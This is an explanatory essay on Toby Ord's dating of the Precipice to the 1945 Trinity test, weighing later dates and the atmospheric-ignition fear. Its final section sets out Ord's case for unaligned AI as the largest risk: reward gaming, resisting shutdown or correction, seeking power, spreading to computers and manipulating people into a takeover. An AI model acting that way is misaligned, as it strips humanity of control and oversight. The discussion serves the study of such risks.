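# Toby Ord's dating of the Precipice to the Trinity test of 1945

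## What Ord says began on 16 July 1945, and why

The Precipice is the name the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord coined for the period of history in which humanity is at high risk of destroying itself. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) dates the start of this period to the explosion of the first atomic bomb. Scientists and soldiers of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb during the Second World War, set it off before dawn on 16 July 1945 in the New Mexico desert, in a test code-named Trinity. In *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Carr (2021) describes the test as the scientific high point of the project. Three weeks later, an American aircraft dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

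Ord came to the subject from the ethics of global health and poverty. He founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, and helped start the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. His main thesis in *The Precipice*, which he wrote for general readers, is that protecting humanity's future is the defining challenge of our time.

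*The Precipice* is about existential risks, which Ord defines as risks that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the plainest case. The book also lists a collapse of civilisation from which humanity could never recover, and a permanent dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that nobody can undo. A dark age that lasted a thousand years and then ended would not count, however many people it killed, because humanity's potential would remain. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), episode *#72* of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord added that the catastrophe happens when humanity loses its potential, which may be well before anyone dies. If an asteroid were on its way, the catastrophe would happen at the last moment when somebody could still have launched a mission to deflect it.

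### A fourth transition

Ord places the bomb at the end of a long growth in human power. He argues that a lone human is not a remarkable animal, and that humans became powerful by cooperating, first in bands of a few dozen and then across generations, each passing its small innovations to the next. This accumulation sped up sharply three times. In the Agricultural Revolution, about 10,000 years ago, farming cut the land each person needed by a factor of a hundred, and cities and states followed. The Scientific Revolution, about 400 years ago, gave people a systematic way to test explanations and reject the bad ones. Then, in the Industrial Revolution, the steam engine let people use the energy of coal for mechanical work, and income began to grow faster than population. The share of people living on less than two dollars a day, in today's terms, fell from 19 in 20 before the Industrial Revolution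 to one in ten when Ord wrote.

The bomb began a fourth transition, which Ord considers at least as significant as the other three. In a later essay, *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves* (2020), he reasons that if the Industrial Revolution had not come when it did, people would probably still have turned to fossil fuels eventually. Breakthroughs of that kind mostly affect how soon humanity reaches a given stage, whereas a weapon that could end humanity affects whether it reaches any later stages.

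This transition also has an exact date, unlike the others, such as the start of farming. Ord says the bomb came suddenly, from a scientific breakthrough that few people could have predicted, whereas climate change grew out of centuries of scaling up old technologies. Wiblin and colleagues cite the book's example of the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" and within four years was overseeing the world's first reactor.

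Ord calls nuclear weapons "a discontinuous change in human power". One of his examples is Hiroshima, where one bomb did the damage of thousands. The other, a single bomb with more energy than every explosive used in the Second World War, is a hydrogen bomb and dates from the 1950s.

Ord thinks the jump in power matters more because humanity's wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". Mammalian species typically last about a million years, so he compares humanity, at 200,000 years old, to a sixteen-year-old in a life of eighty years. He cites the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ warfare, as an example of humanity's weak institutions. According to The Irish Times' review of *The Precipice*, he found that it had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's.

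Ord's main example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. American warships dropped small depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Its captain had no radio contact and did not know whether war had already begun, and he ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer on board agreed. On any of the three other submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to fire it. But B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, and he refused. Ord puts the chance that the crisis would have escalated to nuclear war with the Soviet Union at between 10 and 50 per cent. He warns against treating that as the chance of the end of humanity, since it is far from certain that such a war would have ended humanity.

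The claim about wisdom is less precise than the claim about power because wisdom, unlike explosive energy, has no unit. It is therefore hard to say how far wisdom has fallen behind power, or whether the gap was wider in 1946 than in 1914. The date doesn't depend on the size of this gap, because the change on 16 July 1945 was in power.

### The threshold

Ord makes two claims about the moment of the detonation. The first is that human power reached the point "where we might be able to destroy ourselves". The second is that anthropogenic risk (existential risk from human action or technology) exceeded natural risk (existential risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes) for the first time. Reviewers tended to pick up the first claim. In *How to avoid extinction*, Raines (2020) describes the test as the moment when humans gained the power to destroy themselves. Ord emphasised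 the second claim when he spoke to Andy Fitch about the book, describing the Precipice as the era that humanity entered when the risks it posed to itself rose above the natural background.

The first claim could be true of a civilisation and the second false, if it had the means to destroy itself but almost no chance of ever using them. Ord hedges the first claim in his essay, granting that nobody is completely sure whether nuclear war could destroy humanity and saying that 1945 was the first time it became plausible that it could. The second claim requires only a modest probability of self-destruction, because the natural background risk is so small.

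### How small natural risk is

Ord estimates natural risk mainly from how long humans have survived. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. Suppose nature poses the same existential risk, *r*, in every century. The chance of surviving all 2,000 centuries is then (1 − *r*)²⁰⁰⁰, which falls very fast as *r* grows.

| Natural risk per century | Chance of surviving 2,000 centuries |
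|---|---|
| 1% (1 in 100) | about 2 in a billion |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | about 14% |
| 0.05% (1 in 2,000) | about 37% |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | about 82% |

The natural risk therefore cannot be as high as 1 per cent a century unless humanity has had almost unbelievable luck. A risk of 0.1 per cent would require only a little luck. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the record supports a figure below about 1 in 2,000, and his own estimate is about 1 in 10,000 a century. The lifespans of other species fit that estimate. A mammalian species that lasts a million years survives for 10,000 centuries, which is about what one would expect at that risk.

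This method is attractive because the survival record reflects every natural hazard, including those nobody has discovered. Scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters. They discovered gamma-ray bursts, intense flashes of radiation from other galaxies, by accident during the Cold War, while using satellites to look for nuclear tests. A list of natural hazards drawn up in 1940 would therefore have left out a good deal.

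It assumes that natural risk hasn't risen over time. Ord thinks it has more likely fallen, since humans spent some 130,000 of their 200,000 years on one continent and now live on many, with a wider range of crops and technologies. He makes an exception for pandemics and does not count even "natural" ones as natural risks for this purpose, because travel and trade now allow a new disease to spread further than it once could, and human activity may also help to start outbreaks.

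Wiblin raised a different objection. He imagined thousands of inhabited planets, most of which are destroyed in every century. The people on the remaining planets would always look back on an unbroken record and conclude that they were safe. Ord replied that if the risk were high, nearly everyone who asked whether they were safe would be asking early in the history of their species, and almost nobody would be asking after 2,000 centuries. His other interviewer, Arden Koehler, objected that a species might need much of that time to become clever enough to ask. Ord accepted that this complicates the argument, and that some theories of how to reason from one's own existence would, if true, cause problems for parts of the book. This leaves a gap in the argument, but how long other mammal species have lasted gives the estimate some support that does not depend on human survival.

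No comparable record exists for anthropogenic risk. The atomic bomb was less than 75 years old when *The Precipice* came out. Even if humanity had faced a 50 per cent risk of destroying itself per century since the bomb's arrival, it would have had roughly a 60 per cent chance of surviving 75 years, so its survival since Trinity is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Ord says the lack of a reassuring record doesn't show that anthropogenic risks are high, but means they have to be judged on other evidence. He also allows that whatever resilience brought people through ice ages might help a little against disasters they cause themselves.

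### Three figures

Ord estimates natural risk at 1 in 10,000 a century. His best guess is that humanity faced a risk of about 1 in 100 in the twentieth century and faces a risk of about 1 in 6 in this one. By these estimates, the risk was about a hundred times the natural level in the twentieth century and is well over a thousand times that level in this one. Most of the increase comes from technologies that did not exist in 1945, above all advanced AI and engineered pandemics.

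Ord presents the numbers as personal judgements, accurate to an order of magnitude at best, and says that a reader could follow his account of the science and still arrive at different figures. He gives them anyway because a phrase such as "a grave risk" could mean anything from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. In estimating 1 in 6, he assumes that people will recognise the dangers and act on them. If the world mostly ignores them, his estimate is about 1 in 3. Four years after the book, Ord (2024) judged that the risk of nuclear war had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race.

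The relevant figure for the date is Ord's 1 in 100, but it is too coarse to establish it. It covers the whole twentieth century, including more than four decades in which nobody had a nuclear weapon and several more in which two superpowers had enormous numbers of them. The same total could come from a negligible risk in 1945 and a much larger one in 1962. If Ord is even roughly right, human risk overtook natural risk at some point in the century. Dating that point to the Trinity test requires a further argument about what the first bombs could do and what their makers feared, including that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

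### The Anthropocene

The Trinity test has also been proposed as the start of the Anthropocene, an epoch that some geologists wanted to add to the official timescale to mark the time in which human activity dominates the Earth's environment. Proposed starting points have included the extinction of large prehistoric animals, the start of farming, the crossing of the Atlantic, the Industrial Revolution and the early nuclear tests. In 2015 the geologist Jan Zalasiewicz and colleagues suggested that the epoch began at the second the Trinity device detonated.

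Ord notes that the Anthropocene and the Precipice might both officially begin with the first atomic test, but for quite different reasons. Geologists would choose the test mainly because it is convenient for dating, while Ord chooses it because of the risk nuclear weapons pose to human survival. Geological epochs typically last millions of years, but Ord thinks of the Precipice as a period of human history, like the Enlightenment, that will probably end within a few centuries.

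The formal proposal to recognise the Anthropocene dated its start to the early 1950s, when plutonium from hydrogen bomb tests begins to show clearly in the mud of a Canadian lake. A specialist commission voted the proposal down in March 2024, and the International Union of Geological Sciences upheld the result, so the term remains informal. Ord's claim is about danger and does not depend on the geological evidence.

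### Sagan, Schell and the same date

Ord took much of the framework from earlier writers, above all the astronomer Carl Sagan. The first chapter of *The Precipice* opens with a passage from Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) about civilisations on many planets that discover science and quickly acquire the power to alter their worlds. Some set limits on what they do and "safely pass through the time of perils", and others perish. Ord's Precipice is humanity's time of perils. Ord also took from Sagan the diagnosis that humans "have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise".

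The journalist Jonathan Schell had already counted humanity's life with nuclear weapons from 16 July 1945 in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). Ord also credits Schell with being, as far as he knows, the first to see that killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone, because it would destroy the future along with the present. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit gave this idea its best-known form. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit held that the larger difference is between the last two, because only the third outcome ends human history, whereas most people think it is between the first two. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom widened the idea from extinction to existential risk in general.

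The journalist Bryan Walsh gave the same starting date shortly before Ord's book appeared. Walsh (2019) visited the Trinity site and described the test as the split second that began "the era of man-made existential risk".

Schell feared that a nuclear war would destroy the ozone layer and leave the Earth uninhabitable. Sagan and four colleagues proposed in 1983 that smoke from burning cities would rise above the clouds, where rain could not wash it out, and cause a nuclear winter, years of darkness and cold in which crops would fail around the world. According to The New York Review of Books, that prospect helped move Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev to negotiate cuts in their arsenals. Those arsenals held tens of thousands of warheads, many far more powerful than the Trinity device. In the summer of 1945 the United States had only a handful of bombs, and no other country had any.

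## The case for a later date: what the first atomic bombs could and could not do

The United States could destroy several cities with its atomic bombs in 1945, but not humanity. Some writers therefore place the real change in the 1950s, when physicists learned to build thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium or plutonium. In a hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion heats hydrogen until its nuclei fuse, which can release hundreds or thousands of times as much energy.

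### 1952: the first hydrogen bomb

The physicist Frank Close argues for 1952 in *Destroyer of Worlds*, his history of the nuclear age. According to a review in Engelsberg Ideas, *The day we learned how to end the world*, he thinks "the world moved to a more dangerous path" with Ivy Mike, the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test, which vaporised a Pacific island. His case rests more on the explosions this test made possible than on the test itself. He quotes the physicist Herbert York, who recalled that people had thought fission bombs were limited in power, but that scientists now seemed to have learned to build "bombs whose power was boundless".

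The limit York had in mind is physical. Designers of a fission bomb must keep its fuel below the critical mass, the amount that sustains a chain reaction, until the moment of firing, and this restricts how much they can use. Fusion fuel has no critical mass, so they can keep adding more. The Trinity device yielded the equivalent of about 20 kilotons of TNT. The largest hydrogen bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, yielded 50 megatons, about 2,500 times as much.

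In 1945, before anyone had built a hydrogen bomb, scientists at Los Alamos estimated that somewhere between 10 and 100 "Supers", as they called them, could put the human race in peril, according to Business Insider's *Here's how many 'super nukes' American scientists thought it would take*. Two years later, Reines (1947), in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, calculated that spreading a lethal dose of radiation over the whole world would take about three fission bombs of the Nagasaki type for every person alive. He thought the calculation good only to a factor of 20, but even an error that large would leave one bomb for every six or seven people. His result shows that fission bombs were very far from producing the one global effect that scientists could then calculate. It does not prove that they could never threaten humanity, because Reines counted only radiation and nobody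 yet knew about nuclear winter.

If 1945 is too early because the United States had too few bombs, the same objection applies to Close's date of 1952. The country had tested only one Super by then, and by the Los Alamos estimate it would have needed at least ten.

### 1954: Castle Bravo

Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, prefers 1954 to 1945. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands* (Torres 2023) describes how the explosion threw some ten million tons of radioactive coral into the air. The debris fell across about 7,000 square miles of ocean and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Instruments picked up traces in Japan, Australia, India, the United States and parts of Europe. Scientists concluded that the fallout from a thermonuclear war might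 reach every inhabited region, including countries that were not bombed.

Torres argues that almost no one connected the bomb with human extinction before this test, and that the connection was everywhere afterwards. The main evidence comes from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was writing his first article about the bomb, *The Atomic Bomb* (Russell, 1945), when he learned of the attack on Nagasaki. In it he warned that "either we shall all perish" or people would have to acquire some common sense. But when he described the next war in detail, he predicted that both sides would lose all their large cities and that the world would be left with small farming communities, as in the Dark Ages. By 1954 he was writing of "the extermination of mankind". In a BBC broadcast that December, he told six or seven million listeners that the best authorities all thought a war with hydrogen bombs "quite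 likely to put an end to the human race".

The following year Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto that reused much of the broadcast. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, quote its version of the same sentence, which says such a war "might possibly" end the human race. The scientists who signed it evidently agreed that the danger was real, but the claim they agreed on was weaker than the one Russell had broadcast.

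Russell's writing plainly changed, but his 1945 article had already reported that the bomb's makers feared it "might destroy not only the enemy, but the whole planet". He thought they had overcome the difficulty, and he did not dwell on it. Still, a newspaper reader in Glasgow could have learned within two weeks of Hiroshima that scientists had considered the possibility. Torres says "almost" no one, so this exception does not refute the claim. The evidence from 1954 is a good guide to when the fear became common but a weaker guide to when the danger began, particularly as Torres thinks the fear of extinction by fallout, though reasonable given the science of the day, turned out to be overblown.

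The writing of Günther Anders, a German Jewish philosopher, supports both the earlier and the later date. Torres reports that he wanted a new calendar with 1945 as year zero, and that in 1958 he wrote of living in "the Year 13 of the Calamity". He counted from Hiroshima, three weeks after Trinity. Yet in 1956 he had divided history into three periods. In the first, all people are mortal. In the second, which began with the Holocaust, all people are killable. In the third, humankind as a whole is killable, and according to Torres, Anders held that this period began with thermonuclear weapons. He apparently saw no conflict in dating the calamity from 1945 and the power to kill everyone from the hydrogen bomb.

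These rival datings are not replies to Ord. Torres's essay does not name him, Russell and Anders wrote decades before *The Precipice*, and the review of Close's book argues against the popular view that Trinity was the turning point but does not mention Ord.

### Too few bombs

The size of the arsenals also counts against 1945. CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table from an Indian disarmament coalition, gives these numbers of warheads:

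| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 369 | 5 |
| 1951 | 640 | 25 |
| 1952 | 1,005 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,436 | 120 |
| 1954 | 2,063 | 150 |
| 1955 | 3,057 | 200 |

Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives the same American totals, but counts only 2,200 of the 3,057 warheads of 1955 as active. A nuclear war between two nuclear powers was impossible until the first Soviet test in August 1949. The editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* responded to that test by moving the magazine's Doomsday Clock, its symbol of how close humanity is to destroying itself, from seven minutes before midnight to three. Beard and Bronson recount that the magazine moved it only one minute closer in 1953, in response to the hydrogen bomb.

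Ord's own account of how nuclear war might cause extinction depends on arsenals that did not exist in 1945. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), a study of the Manhattan Project, Ord describes an all-out war between nations with "large stockpiles of advanced nuclear weapons", in which burning cities bring on a nuclear winter. He says nobody knows how severe the winter would be or how long it would last, and he calls human extinction "a live possibility".

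Torres is more doubtful and writes that the most recent studies suggest even an all-out thermonuclear war would not cause extinction. People live in Antarctica, Siberia, the Amazon and the middle of the Pacific, and killing every one of them would be hard. The two views differ less than they seem to, because Ord is concerned with existential risk, which includes more than extinction. If humanity were reduced to the scattered farming communities Russell described in 1945 and could never rebuild, that would already be an existential catastrophe. Climate models that predict the size of a famine do not show whether the survivors could rebuild.

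If Torres is right about extinction, neither Ivy Mike nor Castle Bravo marks the point when people gained the power to exterminate humanity, so the later dates face the same objection as 1945. Anyone who rejects 1945 because six bombs could not have killed everyone must also ask whether the bombs of 1954, or of any year since, could have.

### The fear that one bomb might be enough

A single bomb might have ended humanity in one way, by igniting the atmosphere, and this is the best argument for choosing the Trinity test in particular. In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, gathered a small group of physicists at Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among those present. They were discussing whether a fission bomb could ignite a mass of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen,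 when Teller asked what such a bomb would do to the air. If its heat made the nitrogen in the air fuse, and that fusion heated the surrounding air enough to fuse in turn, the reaction might spread around the world.

Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to cross the country by train to consult his superior, Arthur Compton, at a lakeside house in Michigan. (Nautilus dates this visit to 1943, but Bethe's recollection and most other accounts put it in 1942.) Compton recalled thinking that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. Meanwhile, Bethe had checked the calculation. He told the journalist John Horgan in 1991 that he had found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Horgan published the full interview in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

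Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the reasoning in a classified Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. The report dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test, though some sources give earlier dates. Hot Air's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019) places it six months before Trinity, which would make it part of the evidence for going ahead. A seminar notice from IFPAN, the physics institute of the Polish Academy of Sciences, places it in April 1946. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier, unpublished report in 1943, so the physicists did have calculations before Trinity.

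The argument of 1946 compares two rates. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release up to 17.7 million electronvolts, mostly as the energy of fast-moving fragments. The fragments heat the other nuclei around them, and the nuclei pass some of this heat to the electrons. Hot electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and because air is transparent to these X-rays, their energy escapes. The reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than radiation carries it away. The report therefore defines a safety factor:

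safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

Ignition requires a safety factor below 1. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed that they fuse about as easily as their size allows, which exaggerates the danger. Even so, the factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, though it fell as the temperature rose. Only a bomb far larger than any then planned could have produced the most dangerous temperatures, and a further effect would have increased the energy lost to radiation in such a large fireball. The report ends less firmly than it begins, conceding that "some other less simple mode of burning" might sustain itself and calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

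That experimental basis came later. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes an accelerator built at Oak Ridge in the early 1950s to measure these reactions. The young physicists who did the work were not told directly why the data were wanted. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, showed that no nuclear explosion could ignite the air or the sea. Igniting the oceans would take 20 times as much deuterium as they contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

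### How large the risk was on the morning of the test

Ord's threshold requires human-made risk to exceed natural risk, which he puts at about 1 in 10,000 a century, or about 1 in a million a year. If a careful physicist in July 1945 should have given atmospheric ignition a probability of 1 in 100,000, then the Trinity test carried about ten times as much existential risk as nature poses in a year.

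A probability of 1 in 100,000 would follow from only a 1 per cent chance that the reassuring calculation contained a serious mistake and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the atmosphere would ignite if it did. Compton supposedly arrived at a lower figure. The writer Pearl Buck interviewed him in 1959 and, according to Horgan, reported that he had approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. Nautilus gives the limit as three in a million, which is nine times as high. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations match Compton's memoirs almost word for word. Neither figure deserves much confidence. But even a one in three million risk on a single morning would be more than a hundred times the natural risk for that day, though only a third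 of the natural risk for the year.

Bethe wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He was right about the physics, so if risk means physical chance, the risk of ignition at the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 was zero.

Risk can also mean the probability that the available evidence supports, which is what people need when deciding whether to go ahead. A doctor who gives a patient an untested drug takes a risk even if the drug turns out to be harmless. Ord's figure for natural risk is also this kind of probability. No large asteroid was on course to hit the Earth in 1945, so the physical chance of an impact that year was also about zero. Anyone who counts the ignition risk as zero because ignition was physically impossible should also count that year's asteroid risk as zero, and the comparison between human and natural risk then loses most of its meaning.

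Not every fear creates a risk. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a fission chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler joked about scientists setting the globe on fire. Their alarm reflected ignorance of the physics. The relevant probability is the one a well-informed person should have assigned, and the witnesses differ on it. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain at the time. But according to Time, he told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee after the war only that it seemed "extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs could ignite the air or the sea. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risks had been greater at the first test than they would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller was trying to win support for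 the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to exaggerate the earlier danger. Wiescher and Langanke write that without measurements of the fusion rates, ignition "could not be deemed impossible".

Ord supports the doubters with the example of Castle Bravo. The Los Alamos physicists expected the bomb to yield 5 megatons, and it yielded about three times that. (Torres gives six megatons predicted and 15 produced.) The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the physicists had assumed that one of them, lithium-7, would contribute nothing, but it contributed more energy than the other. Ord points out that they had spent much longer on this calculation than on the one about ignition, and knew more about fusion by then. He thinks the world should have demanded less than a 1 per cent chance of a major error before Trinity, and doubts that the scientists had met that standard. Wartime secrecy ruled out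 outside review, and the scientists had a motive to believe that a weapon their country wanted was safe. He suggests that a second team could have worked on the problem independently, and a "red team" could have argued against the test.

Castle Bravo is fair evidence that excellent physicists can overlook a reaction, but it is weaker evidence about ignition, because ignition would have required a large mistake in the calculation, in the dangerous direction. The physicists expected lithium-7 to be inert and had no reason to build in a margin against it, whereas the 1946 report on ignition exaggerated the danger wherever the physics was uncertain. Castle Bravo makes a 1 per cent chance of error easy to accept, but the figure of 1 in 100,000 depends just as much on how likely ignition was if there had been an error, and the test provides no estimate of that probability.

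Some people at the test site had not entirely dismissed the idea that the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether it would. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, expected a quick flash. When the light lasted for seconds, he first thought the atmosphere had ignited.

### What a start date can mark

Much of the disagreement over dates arises because writers are dating the start of different things. If the date marks when weapons could actually destroy humanity, 1945 is too early. That capability came as the arsenals grew in the 1950s or later, and no single test marks it. If the date marks the invention that made such arsenals possible, Close's 1952 is the best choice.

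Trinity has a better claim to mark the start of the Precipice if the date is based on probability. On the evidence of the time, the test may well have been the first moment when human activity posed a greater risk of destroying humanity than nature did. But the risk of igniting the atmosphere ended within seconds, when the fireball stopped growing. For the next four years, the United States had a small number of fission bombs and no nuclear-armed opponent, and the risk that a war would end humanity may have been below the natural level. Some worry about ignition returned with underwater and thermonuclear tests, but the main danger came from war, and it built up over the 1950s. The ignition risk can therefore explain why the threshold was crossed on 16 July 1945, but not why a period of high risk began that day.

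If the Precipice were dated by public awareness, it would begin in 1954, as Torres shows, although a few physicists had worried about the end of the world since 1942. Ord's claim does not depend on awareness, because people can be in danger without knowing it, as they were from asteroids for nearly all of history.

The date can also mark the start of a path that leads to danger, and Trinity fits this reading best. Every hydrogen bomb has used a fission bomb as its trigger, and the Soviet Union, helped by spies at Los Alamos, tested its own fission bomb four years later. In 1965, when asked about talks with the Soviet Union to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, Oppenheimer said they were twenty years too late and "should have been done the day after Trinity". One could start the path earlier, with the discovery of fission in December 1938, or with Fermi's suggestion to Teller in 1941 that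 a fission explosion might ignite deuterium. But all five major powers that Ord studied began work on a bomb during the war, and none of them knew that it could be done until Trinity showed that it could in July 1945. On this reading, though, humanity only began to acquire the power to destroy itself in 1945, which is a weaker claim than that it might already have had that power.

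## Why Ord ranks unaligned AI as the largest risk of the period

Ord thinks unaligned AI is the largest risk of the Precipice, though the technology did not exist when the period began. Unaligned AI is AI whose goals do not match human interests and which may become more powerful than humanity. Ord puts the chance that it will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war.

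### From intelligence to control

Ord argues that humans control what happens on Earth because of their intelligence and their ability to communicate, learn and work in teams. He told Wiblin and colleagues that blackbirds and orangutans do not control their own futures because they cannot match humans in these abilities. If people built a machine with more of these abilities than humanity has, they would lose the advantage that put them in charge.

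A very capable AI system would be less dangerous if its goals matched human ones, but Ord thinks this would be hard to arrange. When he was writing, the leading AI systems learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high numerical reward. Those actions may not be what its designers intended. In an interview, *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord described a program that scored more points in an Atari game by hopping back and forth across the edge of the screen until a prize appeared nearby. This is harmless in a game, but nobody knows how to write a reward that covers everything people care about, and a very capable system might pursue an incomplete one just as effectively.

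The designers might notice the mistake and try to correct it. Ord expects an intelligent agent to resist, because a system that people switch off or reprogram can no longer achieve its current goal. Resisting requires no feelings or survival instinct. A robot trained to deliver pizzas learns to avoid holes because falling into one would prevent the delivery. By the same reasoning, a more capable system would seek money, computing power and influence, which are useful for almost any goal.

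Ord argues that an AI system could be hard to contain even if it is only a program on a computer. Hitler and Stalin were each one person, but they came to control a large share of the world's military power by manipulating others. An AI system could spread to millions of unsecured computers and pay, threaten or entice people to act for it. In *The Precipice*, Ord imagines one that builds a large criminal underworld and grows as powerful as a nation state.

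Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that an unaligned AI might keep humans alive because they would be the most interesting thing within its reach. This would still be an existential catastrophe by his definition, because humanity would have permanently lost control of its future.

### The risks compared

*The Precipice* gives these estimates of the chance that each risk will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years:

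| Risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
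| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

The "other" anthropogenic risks include permanent dystopias, nanotechnology and dangerous microbes brought back from other planets.

If the risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is the product of the chances of escaping each one. For the first seven rows, that is

0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.82

The total risk is therefore about 18 per cent, close to Ord's rounded figure of 1 in 6. The last four rows barely change it. Without AI the total would be about 9 per cent, so AI contributes slightly more risk than everything else combined. It also contributes 100 times as much as nuclear war.

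Ord ranks nuclear war low because he finds it hard to see how it would destroy civilisation everywhere. In a nuclear winter, people in New Zealand might be unable to buy microchips from China, but he sees no clear reason why their society would collapse. His estimate of 1 in 1,000 mainly covers effects that scientists have not thought of. After all, nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years before anyone proposed nuclear winter. The estimate leaves out the indirect effects of war. Ord thinks that wars between great powers add more than a percentage point to the century's total risk, mostly by making other dangers worse.

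Intent explains much of the gap between the highest and lowest risks in Ord's table. He rates engineered pandemics as over 300 times as dangerous as natural ones because the makers of a weapon may be trying to kill as many people as possible, while evolution favours viruses that spread, and killing the host only sometimes helps them do so. Wiblin similarly argued that a disease would not seek out the last 1 per cent of people, on remote islands or in submarines, but an AI system trying to take control would have a reason to act against anyone who could stop it.

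### Where the 1 in 10 comes from

Ord explained his figure to Wiblin and colleagues as the product of two probabilities. He gave a 50 per cent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 per cent chance that, if they did, they would fail to stay in charge of their future:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Ord based the first number on his own knowledge of the field, and noted that the results of surveys of AI experts and of the public were similar. The expert surveys are less reliable than this suggests. In the one he cites, researchers on average gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. But Ord reports in a footnote that the date was 2138 when some of them were asked about all occupations instead of all tasks.

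Ord had less evidence for the 20 per cent. His main evidence was that the people trying to align AI with human values were finding it extremely difficult and were not very hopeful. Koehler suggested that an obvious danger might correct itself, because nobody would finish building a machine that was likely to destroy them. Ord answered that governments had built nuclear arsenals knowing what they could do, and that the arguments about AI would probably remain uncertain. Some developers would put the risk at 50 per cent and others at 2 per cent, and those with the lowest estimates would go ahead.

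Koehler also noticed that Ord tended to rate risks higher the less precedent they had. Ord agreed that the connection was strong, since a long record can show that a risk is low and AI has no such record. So part of his 10 per cent estimate for AI reflects ignorance. That is legitimate in a probability meant to guide decisions, but the figure could fall a long way as people learn more, even if nobody makes the world safer.

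Ord says that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". The risk from AI in his table could therefore be as low as 1 in 30 and the risk from engineered pandemics as high as 1 in 10, which would reverse their order. His ranking of AI above nuclear war is more secure. Even if the risk from AI were a third of his estimate and the risk from nuclear war three times his estimate, the risk from AI would still be about 11 times as large.

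Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, found even a factor-of-3 margin of error surprisingly confident for such a subject. But Ord's practical conclusion does not require much precision. He told Wiblin and colleagues that someone who put the AI risk at 2 per cent would not disagree with him by much and should act similarly. In 2026 he argued that a 1 per cent chance of human extinction would mean 80 million deaths in expectation, more than in the Second World War.

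### Fodor's lower estimate

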